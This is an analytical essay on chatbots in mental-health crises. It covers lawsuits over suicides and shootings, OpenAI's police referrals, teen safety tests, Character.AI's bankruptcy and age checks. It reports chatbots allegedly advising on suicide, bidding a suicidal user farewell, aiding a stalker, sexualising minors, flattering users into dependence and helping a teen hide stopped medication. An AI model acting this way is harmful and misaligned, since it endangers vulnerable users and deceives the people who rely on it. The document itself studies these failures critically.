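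Other companies' models did not all improve as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in 64.1% of its replies, and a version of Grok 4.20 did so in about 70%. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones, and extra reasoning before answering made little difference. The small model Qwen3.5-9B rarely produced delusional content, but it discouraged violence or self-harm in only 5% of the replies judged on that point, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

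When the researchers lengthened conversations by adding 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Short tests may therefore make chatbots look safer than they are for the people who use them most. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that most tests also bypass the public chat services.

Replaying old conversations also has two drawbacks. Each model had to continue a story that another chatbot had helped to build, and might never have got that far by itself. Its replies also had no effect on what the user wrote next. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) avoids the first problem by sending each of 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who is isolated, short of sleep and increasingly suspicious of technology. After the last message, Claude Opus 4.1 ended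 the conversation instead of answering. Because the user was scripted, the test cannot show whether ending the conversation would have helped a real person or left them more alone.

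## The care owed when someone is in danger

When a user seems likely to die or to hurt somebody, a chatbot can keep talking, recommend a crisis line or end the conversation, and the company that runs it can alert someone else. How much the company should do depends on what it owes the people involved. Courts have long decided what people owe each other when someone is in danger, and they expect far more of a therapist than of a stranger.

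### The therapist, the doctor and the stranger

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to another person. A duty to warn is a narrower obligation to alert a threatened person or the police when someone appears dangerous.

In most of the United States, and in many other countries with English-style law, someone who sees a stranger drowning has no legal duty to throw a rope, although most people would think it wicked not to. This changes if the bystander pushed the stranger in, or began a rescue and carelessly left him worse off.

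A doctor who takes on a patient must treat them as competently as a reasonable doctor would, which includes asking the right questions, explaining risks and arranging any follow-up. She has no such duty to a fellow dinner guest who mentions a headache.

A therapist has similar duties to a patient and must also keep the patient's secrets, but may owe something to other people too. In 1969 a student in Berkeley killed a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, about two months after telling a university psychologist that he meant to. The psychologist had told the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go, but nobody warned Tarasoff. California's highest court ruled in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, calling the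 police or taking other steps. Other states have defined the duty differently, and some permit a warning without requiring one.

A chatbot company is closer to someone who has begun a rescue than to a passing stranger, because it invited the conversation, may charge for it, and runs a program whose replies affect what the user does next. It should therefore at least not make things worse. But it lacks much of what justifies a therapist's heavier duty. A therapist has agreed to treat the patient, knows who they are and sees perhaps thirty people a week. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and it often can't tell a threat from a line in someone's novel.

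The comparison also depends on what the company knows. If no employee has seen a conversation, the company is like any manufacturer, which should design its product with foreseeable users in mind. Once a trained reviewer has read the messages and thinks someone may die, the company knows some of what a therapist would know and can hardly be considered a bystander.

If companies owed care only to users they knew were in danger, they would have a reason not to look for danger. OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A sensible duty of care would therefore include a reasonable effort to notice danger.

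### Two suicides

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that it advised him on methods and offered to help with a suicide note. When he worried that they would blame themselves, it allegedly told him that he did not "owe them survival". Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* discusses their claims alongside those of Zane Shamblin's parents, who allege that ChatGPT caused their 23-year-old son's mental illness and suicide. At about 4 a.m. on the day he died, Shamblin indicated that it was time, and ChatGPT allegedly replied with an affectionate farewell and told him he had done well.

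OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Edwards's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (2025) recounts that the company published a general account of its safeguards shortly after The New York Times reported on his parents' suit. That account, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), names no case. It says that since early 2023 the company has trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, to respond with empathy and to direct people to help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. It also acknowledges that these safeguards sometimes fail, especially in long conversations, and that filters have let some replies through because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

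If the families quote the messages accurately, we can fault ChatGPT without treating it as a therapist, because even a stranger who talked that way to a despairing young man would have failed him. It is harder to say whether a chatbot that avoids such replies must do more, such as tell a parent. A therapist might break a patient's confidence to save his life. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It has since let parents link their accounts to their teenagers', and may notify them if its reviewers see signs of acute distress. In April 2026 it announced a similar feature for adults, who would choose a trusted contact in advance.

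### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI gives the example of a chatbot that correctly directs a user who mentions suicidal intent to a hotline, but many messages later gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI says this happens because parts of the model's safety training degrade as the conversation gets longer.

There are several likely reasons. Late in a long chat, the model is mostly continuing its earlier conversation with the user, so a chatbot that has acted as a loyal confidant for weeks is less likely to refuse firmly than it was on the first day. Developers have probably also trained and tested models mostly on short exchanges, which are much easier to write and judge. And when a conversation becomes too long for the model to take in, the program has to drop or summarise the oldest part, which may include the message in which the user first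 mentioned suicide.

Signs of risk can also be spread across messages that each look harmless. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot who might take in an elderly cat, then how to close a bank account, and then how to word a letter to her sister. If she wrote a week earlier that she couldn't go on, these requests could be signs that she is planning suicide, but a filter that checks only the latest message would miss the connection. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a May 2026 update that is meant to catch such gradual signs.

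### How well chatbots respond in a crisis

Most available figures come from OpenAI. In August 2025 it said GPT-5 gave bad responses in mental health emergencies at least 25% less often than GPT-4o. The Decoder reported that after a later update to GPT-5, the share of replies about suicide that met the company's standards rose from 77% to 91%. External experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also said the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations.

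These are real improvements, but a 91% success rate is less reassuring for someone who exchanges many messages in one night. If each of ten replies had an independent 91% chance of meeting the standard, all ten would meet it only 39% of the time. Failures are not actually independent, since a conversation that has gone wrong once is probably more likely to go wrong again. The 95% figure also doesn't show that long conversations are safer than short ones, because the two figures probably come from different tests.

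The DelusionEval tests by outside researchers are less encouraging, because models more often failed to discourage self-harm in longer conversations. The tests used chats from people who had already been through a delusional spiral, so failures should be more common than in OpenAI's tests, but these users are among those who most need the safeguards to work.

All these tests measure what the chatbot writes, but none measures whether the user is safer an hour later. A reply that gives the right phone number can pass even if the user has already ignored that number five times, though a reply that keeps them talking until morning might do more good.

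### When information becomes treatment

In October 2026 the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

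A leaflet gives information when it tells patients not to stop such a drug suddenly and to agree any reduction with their doctor. A schedule that tells one woman what to take each week is much closer to treatment, because it is fitted to her and she can follow it without consulting anyone else. A doctor writing one would ask about her past seizures, her other medicines and her reasons for wanting to stop, and would arrange to see her as the dose fell. If ChatGPT wrote the schedule without any of this, it gave her what a patient sees of a doctor's work without the checks that protect her.

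A defender could point out that medical textbooks contain tapering schedules too, and that some patients have no doctor to ask. For a patient determined to stop, a gradual plan may be less dangerous than none. This is a good argument for explaining the risks frankly, but a weaker one for setting doses, because the chatbot could use the same reply to persuade the patient to call the prescriber or a pharmacist. A disclaimer that the plan is not medical advice changes little if the plan is complete enough to follow.

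Another lawsuit from 2026 concerns a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. A chatbot can do harm here without offering any treatment, because the symptoms can resemble a pulled muscle or a panic attack. Suppose a man writes that he has been short of breath since yesterday and that his calf is sore, and a chatbot tells him it is probably anxiety. That answer may persuade him to stay at home when he needs to go to a hospital. A doctor would ask whether he had recently had an operation or a long flight, and would send him for tests if she could not rule out a clot.

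A chatbot comes close to a doctor's role whenever it applies medical knowledge to one person in a way that invites them to act, or to do nothing, without a second opinion. It is fair to expect it to ask the obvious questions first, and not to reassure anyone who hasn't answered them. Sending everyone with a tight chest to hospital would be a mistake, because so many people ask that it would fill emergency departments with healthy people and teach users to ignore the advice.

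### Two shootings and a stalker

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and injured others. One survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). The widow of a man who died makes a similar claim in her own suit (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one of the suits over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

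In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems several times flagged the conversations of the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, in February 2026. According to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to Canadian ministers, employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police, and the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold for doing so. OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone.

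Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning". After the police named the shooter, OpenAI found that the same person had been using a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*).

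Much about the case is still unclear. Mother Jones has published what it says were the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, raising the possibility that the chatbot coached the shooter. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. If that account is right, OpenAI faces a more serious accusation than silence, because its product would have added to the danger. Holliday's *‘I shot them’* (2026) reports that the authorities charged an American man in October 2026 with conspiracy over the attack. If he was involved, he may also have influenced the shooter.

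In the third case, the threatened person herself asked for help. A woman in California alleges that ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and wrote false clinical reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to send her death threats. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports her claim that an automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 over "Mass Casualty Weapons". She says a member of OpenAI's safety team restored it the next day, although the chats named people he was targeting.

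Police arrested the man in January 2026 on charges including making bomb threats, but he was found unfit to stand trial and later left a mental health facility, allegedly because of a procedural failure by the state. OpenAI says it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. The woman alleges that she had already sent the company a notice of abuse. She sued on 9 April, and four days later a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until at least 6 May and to give her lawyers the chat logs.

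Blocking an account is a much smaller step than calling the police, and a company can undo it if it was a mistake. But it gives limited protection. The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around a ban by using another account, and a stalker can switch to another company's chatbot.

### How OpenAI's referral policy changed

Since the summer of 2025 OpenAI has lowered its threshold for telling the police and has published more about how it decides.

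| Date | What OpenAI did or announced |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account without telling the police |
| August 2025 | Stated that it may report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but does not report self-harm |
| Some months before February 2026 | Stopped expecting a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack |
| February 2026 | Promised Canada direct contacts with its police and better detection of banned users who return |
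| April 2026 | Stated that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others |
| October 2026 | Reported more than 200 referrals in three months and announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats fixated on violence |

In 2025 OpenAI said that it "may" refer a case, but its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that it does. Mental health and behavioural experts now help its reviewers with difficult cases.

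O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the shooter's account if it discovered it today. But she also wrote that OpenAI had adopted the more flexible criteria "several months" before her letter, which she sent less than a month after the attack. OpenAI therefore had the new criteria while there was still time to report the account, but it apparently had not reviewed the cases it had already closed. Solomon has since said that OpenAI will review old cases under the new criteria, though the company did not specifically confirm this to the Canadian technology site BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

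The figure of 200 referrals is hard to interpret. OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company has not said how many led to an arrest, where they went or how many it made in earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a first safety report in early 2027. It may also temporarily pause a user's account if ChatGPT ends several of their chats over violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

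### The argument for alerting the police

The case for these referrals rests on four premises:

1. A chatbot company sometimes has good reason to believe that a user will seriously harm someone.
2. Telling the police makes that harm less likely.
3. Anyone who can make serious harm to another person much less likely, at a moderate cost, ought to do so.
4. The cost of telling the police in such cases is moderate.

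If all four are true, the company ought to tell the police.

There is fairly good evidence that companies sometimes have such knowledge. A 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he pleaded guilty and was sentenced to eight years' probation, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). He had also been messaging her directly, so detectives could compare those messages with the chat logs. Even in this case, the chats were not fully reliable, because he had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns and his lawyer later said he owned none.

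How often a report prevents harm is less certain. In the Florida case, the police could act within days on a threat against a woman they could find. A report about the Tumbler Ridge account would have reached the Canadian police more than seven months before the attack, and might have described no target or date. The police might have visited the shooter and prevented the attack, or found no grounds to act.

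The moral premise requires more than the law generally does. *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a 2026 article in a Minnesota law journal, notes that American and Canadian laws allow companies to disclose personal information to the authorities in an emergency but do not require them to. Someone who rejects a general duty to rescue strangers can still accept a duty in this case, because the company supplies the tool the user is confiding in and has read what he wrote.

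### False alarms, privacy and silence

Most of the disagreement is about the drawbacks. Serious violence is so rare that even an accurate detector will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them, or one in a million, are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will produce 450 true alarms and about 500,000 false ones. If human reviewers then dismiss 99.9% of the false alarms and keep 90% of the true ones, the police will receive reports on 405 dangerous people and about 500 harmless ones.

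These numbers are invented, but they show why companies need human review, and why even very good review leaves many mistakes. Reviewers also make mistakes in the other direction, as they did with the Tumbler Ridge account and allegedly with the stalker's. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes OpenAI's reviewers as a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

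A false alarm can seriously harm the person reported. A Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed on conversations in which he had allegedly planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies, according to Rijo. Those replies could matter a lot if, for instance, they showed that he had been writing a story with ChatGPT. Futurism also warns that a hoaxer could impersonate someone and type threats to get armed police sent to their home. Many of its readers objected that armed police often make a mental health crisis worse.

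This last objection applies more to warning the police than to warnings in general. The company could sometimes warn the threatened person instead, as the Tarasoff ruling allows a therapist to do, or contact someone the user has chosen. But it can't warn the threatened person if it doesn't know who that is.

Users lose privacy even when every report is correct, because reviewers have to read many innocent conversations to find the ones that warrant a report. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access to what users write. But people tell chatbots things they would not put in an email, and few have read the policy. Therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session, and a chatbot could do so just as easily.

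People who know that a company may report them may stop confiding in its chatbot. An article on the Chinese site Huxiu, *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), compares this to the conflict in the Tarasoff case. If a man keeps his violent thoughts to himself, the chatbot can't talk him down and the company never sees the evidence it would have acted on. The loss may be greatest among people who are a danger only to themselves, since the RAND survey found that many of the young people who turn to a chatbot for help tell nobody else. OpenAI's decision not to report self-harm makes sense for this reason, although some people are a danger both to themselves and to others. The Florida analyst, for example, had written that he would kill himself after killing his former girlfriend.

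None of these drawbacks seems serious enough to outweigh the argument for reporting when a trained reviewer has read the conversation and believes that a particular person is in serious danger. They are a much stronger reason not to report everyone whose messages merely resemble those of past attackers. Cases like the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 fall in between, because the reviewers saw something alarming but no plan. A visit from a local mental health team might suit such cases better than a police report, if there is such a team and the company can reach it.

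In the Florida State case, OpenAI claims both that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn. The first claim is a factual matter that depends on what he wrote and what a reasonable system would have noticed. The second could be correct even if OpenAI had known everything. OpenAI can deny the duty and still report 200 people in three months without contradicting itself, since people often do more than the law demands. But while reporting stays voluntary, each company sets its own threshold and can change it without asking anyone. Anthropic made two police referrals within six weeks in late 2026 and has published no threshold for either, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*.

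## Children and teenagers

Adults who take comfort in a companion chatbot can tell critics that it is their own business. That argument is weaker for a 13-year-old, because children cannot validly consent to some things, their judgment is still developing, and their parents have authority over them. Campaigners for a ban often treat these reasons as one, but the reasons support different kinds of limits.

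### Consent, judgment and parents' authority

The law does not treat a child's agreement to sex with an adult as consent, because a child cannot fully understand what the adult is proposing and is in a poor position to refuse. Sexual role-play with a chatbot is not the same crime, since no adult takes part. But the child still cannot fully understand it, and a character that flatters her and asks her to hide their romance from her parents gets her used to what a real abuser would do. That is a good reason to ban sexual role-play with minors altogether, though the case is weaker for a tame love story written by a 17-year-old, who can borrow much more explicit novels from a library. The argument does not justify keeping children from a chatbot that helps with fractions.

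Children are also in a poor position to agree that a company may store what they confide and later sell it.

Child development experts say teenagers are particularly vulnerable because their brains are not yet fully developed, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). But judgment develops gradually, and partly through practice. This is a better argument for designing chatbots differently for teenagers, such as by never having them claim to have feelings, than for a ban. Adults may need safer design too. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford says anyone who is lonely may be vulnerable, and worries that policymakers will rely too heavily on age gates.

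Parents normally decide which risks a child may take, so they have a claim to information and controls. A general ban takes that decision away from parents who would allow a chatbot, but without controls in the app, parents who object have no say either. Parents' claim weakens as the child grows up. A father may reasonably read a nine-year-old's chats, but a 17-year-old is entitled to some privacy. A girl whose stepfather hits her may need to ask for advice without him finding out.

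### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old from Florida whose case first drew wide attention to companion chatbots, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. She alleges that a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* drew him into a romantic and sexual relationship that led to his death.

Character.AI expressed its condolences and contested the suit. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) reports that in December 2024 the company restricted what teenagers could write to its characters and what the characters could answer, and that in March 2025 it added a weekly email showing parents which characters their child had talked to and for how long. Parents received the email only if the teenager set it up. The company settled with Garcia and other families in January 2026, so no court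 has decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

If the chatbot engaged in sexual role-play with a 14-year-old, as alleged, that was wrong whether or not the chatbot caused his death, because he could not consent.

### Meta's rules on romantic talk with children

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had a rulebook that let its chatbots flirt with children to some extent. Reuters obtained the rulebook in August 2025, and Global News carried its report in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rulebook was more than 200 pages long and defined which replies staff and contractors should accept when building and training the chatbots.

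The rules let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Under these rules, a chatbot could tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece". They did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and conflicted with the company's policies, which prohibit sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. But according to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Senator Markey's office wrote in a letter that the rules repeatedly used children in their examples, even though Meta supposedly bars children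 from its platforms. The document doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots talked to children this way.

Meta announced new controls that October. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) said parents would be able to block particular AI characters or all of them, and that movie ratings for ages 13 and over had inspired the limits on what chatbots could say to teenagers. In January 2026, before those controls were ready, Meta suspended access to its AI characters worldwide for teenagers, and for users who claimed to be adults but whom it suspected of being younger, while it built a new version. Teenagers kept access to Meta's general assistant. The suspension came a week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over its apps' harms to children, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

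### Tests with invented teenagers

In 2025, researchers from ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group, set up five Character.AI accounts for fictional children aged 12 to 15 and spent about 50 hours talking to 50 popular chatbots. They logged 669 harmful replies. Of these, 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 emotional manipulation, 98 violence or self-harm, 58 other risks to mental health, and 44 racism or hate speech. A chatbot playing a *Star Wars* heroine explained to a supposed 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking her antidepressants.

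The total does not show how common such replies are, because ParentsTogether Action doesn't compare it with the number of harmless replies. The researchers also raised some of the sensitive topics themselves, and had longer conversations only with the 26 chatbots that talked most freely. Still, each account was registered to a minor and each tester stated the child's age within five minutes, so Character.AI had two indications that the user was a child.

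General assistants have also responded badly to simulated teenagers. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as three 13-year-olds. Each persona sent ChatGPT 20 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs. The group repeated the questions on a larger scale and classed more than half of 1,200 replies as dangerous, PBS reported. ChatGPT typically warned against the activity and then gave a detailed plan for it. OpenAI said it was still refining ChatGPT's responses.

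The same group and CNN later ran hundreds of tests with accounts that appeared to belong to teenagers planning violence. Eight of ten chatbots gave detailed advice on targets and weapons more than half the time, according to Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026). Only Claude consistently refused, as eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* notes.

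The largest test, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined whether it helps to tell a chatbot that the user is a teenager. It used 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots, based on 106 scenarios written by clinicians. One language model played the teenager, and another judged the replies against 22 safety criteria. Half of the conversations began with an instruction that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to put safety first, avoid romance and discourage dependence.

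| Failure | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging or not addressing emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Responding poorly to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding poorly to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

The overall failure rates are higher than the rate for a typical conversation, because the researchers ran several versions of each scenario and counted the scenario as a failure if any version failed. In the conversations that compared accepting help with declining it, the failure rates without the instruction were about 20% and 24%. No real teenagers checked whether the simulated ones were realistic.

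The instruction worked well when it named something to avoid, but not at all when the chatbot had to notice a hint. Some chatbots save the reasoning they produce before replying, and Mock and colleagues looked at cases where the chatbot identified a risk in that reasoning but skipped or delayed a necessary step. This was almost always because the teenager had refused help. Respecting a refusal is often right with an adult, but a 14-year-old who says she doesn't want to tell anyone may need to hear the suggestion again.

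OpenAI launched the ChatGPT for Teens mode in August 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, covers more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the launch. The institute found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play but, even after the launch, failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than one in four cases where it should have. When a tester told ChatGPT that her friends thought she talked to it too much, it replied in part, "You don't have to stop talking to me", according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

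### Character.AI's ban and bankruptcy

Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in November 2025. On 12 October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware and proposed to sell all or most of its assets (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). It is unclear whether the loss of its teenage users contributed to the bankruptcy filing.

Character.AI's bankruptcy sale raised the question of who would get its users' conversations. The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, and the attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman. Character.AI replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, and the judge encouraged but did not require an appointment, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The attorneys general also set nine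 conditions for handling the data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft sale contract included none of them.

In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. They said the data for sale included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Their earlier filing quoted a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised testers that everything they shared would stay private. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should also hold back the company's AI models until it knows whether Character.AI had a right to the data used to build them.

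Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, won the auction for Character.ai's app, brand and models. It bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney bid a further $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

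Character.AI says this is not a sale to a data broker, adults will keep their accounts and chat histories, and no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer. This answers much of the objection, but the exclusion works only if the company knows which accounts belong to minors. It would miss a child who registered as an adult. If it is based on users' current age, it would also miss what a 19-year-old confided in a character at 16.

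### How companies estimate age

Age assurance means estimating or checking a user's age to apply different rules to minors. The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth, which a child can make up. As late as August 2025, Character.AI did not verify the date users gave. In Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded*, testers easily got around the age gates on companion apps.

Companies can also ask for an identity document, estimate age from a photograph of the user's face, or infer it from behaviour. ChatGPT uses a model that predicts a user's age from the age they gave, how long their account has existed, when and how they use the chatbot, and what they talk about.

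All age estimates let in some minors and turn away some adults, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. Suppose a face scan's estimates are spread around the true age in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. If the service admits anyone who looks 18 or older, about 21% of 16-year-olds get in. Raising the cut-off to 21 lets in only about 2% of them, but it also turns away about 66% of 20-year-olds. These figures are invented, but any imprecise method involves a similar trade-off.

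Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute registered ChatGPT accounts as adults and then said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in conversation but did not switch the accounts to teen mode, even after many days. The accounts may have lacked the months of ordinary use that help a model estimate a user's age, but a child's new account would lack them too.

Adults whom a company mistakes for minors usually have to send a document or a selfie to regain full access, which can link a real name to conversations about an illness or an affair. Inferring age from behaviour does not require a document, but the company has to analyse what everyone writes. An independent checker that passes on only "over 18" or "under 18" would reveal less, but users would have to trust it to delete the evidence. The Character.AI sale shows that a promise about personal data may have to hold after a company changes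 owners.

How much error and intrusion is acceptable in an age check depends on what the check restricts. A strict check is easier to justify for an erotic companion than for a homework helper, because a child who gets past the homework helper's check faces less danger and an adult wrongly classified as a minor gains little there by proving her age.

### Whether alerts reach parents

The Youth AI Safety Institute also tested whether ChatGPT alerts parents with linked accounts. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, but no alerts arrived. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old, wrote about self-harm for 15 minutes, and other conversations lasted up to an hour (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts, so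 the institute suspects that alerts depend more on a user's history than on the seriousness of a message.

OpenAI told NPR that linking takes several hours to take effect and that the testers had not waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. Common Sense Media is a campaign group that also receives money from OpenAI, so it has conflicting interests.

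If OpenAI is right about the delay, many of the failures are weak evidence of how alerts work once they are active. But a mother who links the accounts on the night she becomes worried needs to know that the alerts aren't working yet. The alerts may also be designed to wait for a pattern, since a single message about death could be about *Hamlet*, but this would miss a teenager whose first conversation is the dangerous one. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, mentions a separate test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parents received no warning. These tests are small and cannot show how often alerts arrive in real emergencies.

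In July 2026, Meta added alerts about chats on suicide and self-harm (Hutchinson, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*, 2026). Since October, parents who turn on supervision in the Meta AI app can also see the topics a teenager has raised in the past seven days, though not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). Withholding the conversations protects some privacy, but if a boy has asked whether he might be gay, the topic alone could reveal what he wanted to keep to himself.

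### Help that teenagers would not seek elsewhere

The best argument against keeping teenagers away from chatbots is that some of them would otherwise ask nobody for help. In RAND's survey, most of the young people who had turned to a chatbot when upset had told no one about it. Mock and colleagues cite research finding that adolescents often fear a professional will tell their parents what they say. ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters* warns against confusing how severe a harm is with how common it is, and says most young people have positive experiences with chatbots.

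In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026), child-safety practitioners identified chatbot replies that could harm young people and others that could support them in difficult moments. The study criticises safety tests that assume a refusal is the right answer. A boy who types that his uncle touches him needs to be told that it is not his fault and who could protect him, and a refusal might discourage him from trying again.

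This evidence shows more clearly that teenagers want such help than that they benefit from it. The RAND finding also suggests a risk as well as a possible benefit, because when a teenager has told nobody else, there may be no one to notice a warning sign that the chatbot misses.

Parental alerts may bring help to a child in danger, but they may also discourage a child from talking if she came to the chatbot because it would not tell her parents. Reports to the police may have the same effect. Letting teenagers choose a trusted contact, such as an aunt or a school nurse, would help those who are afraid of someone at home. OpenAI already lets adults do this.

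## Whether chatbots cause the harm

Adults, too, sometimes confide only in a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who shared her suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT but not with her therapist, her parents or her best friend. In the autumn of 2024 she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by late November she had begun talking about depression. People who say that a chatbot caused a death can mean several things.

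| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A chatbot was present | Chat logs, or a reliable account of them |
| It made things worse | A comparison with how the person would have fared with a better reply or no chatbot |
| The harm would not have happened without it | Reason to think the person's other troubles would not have led to the same result |
| Chatbots raise the rate of harm in the population | Rates of harm in groups that are alike except in their chatbot use |

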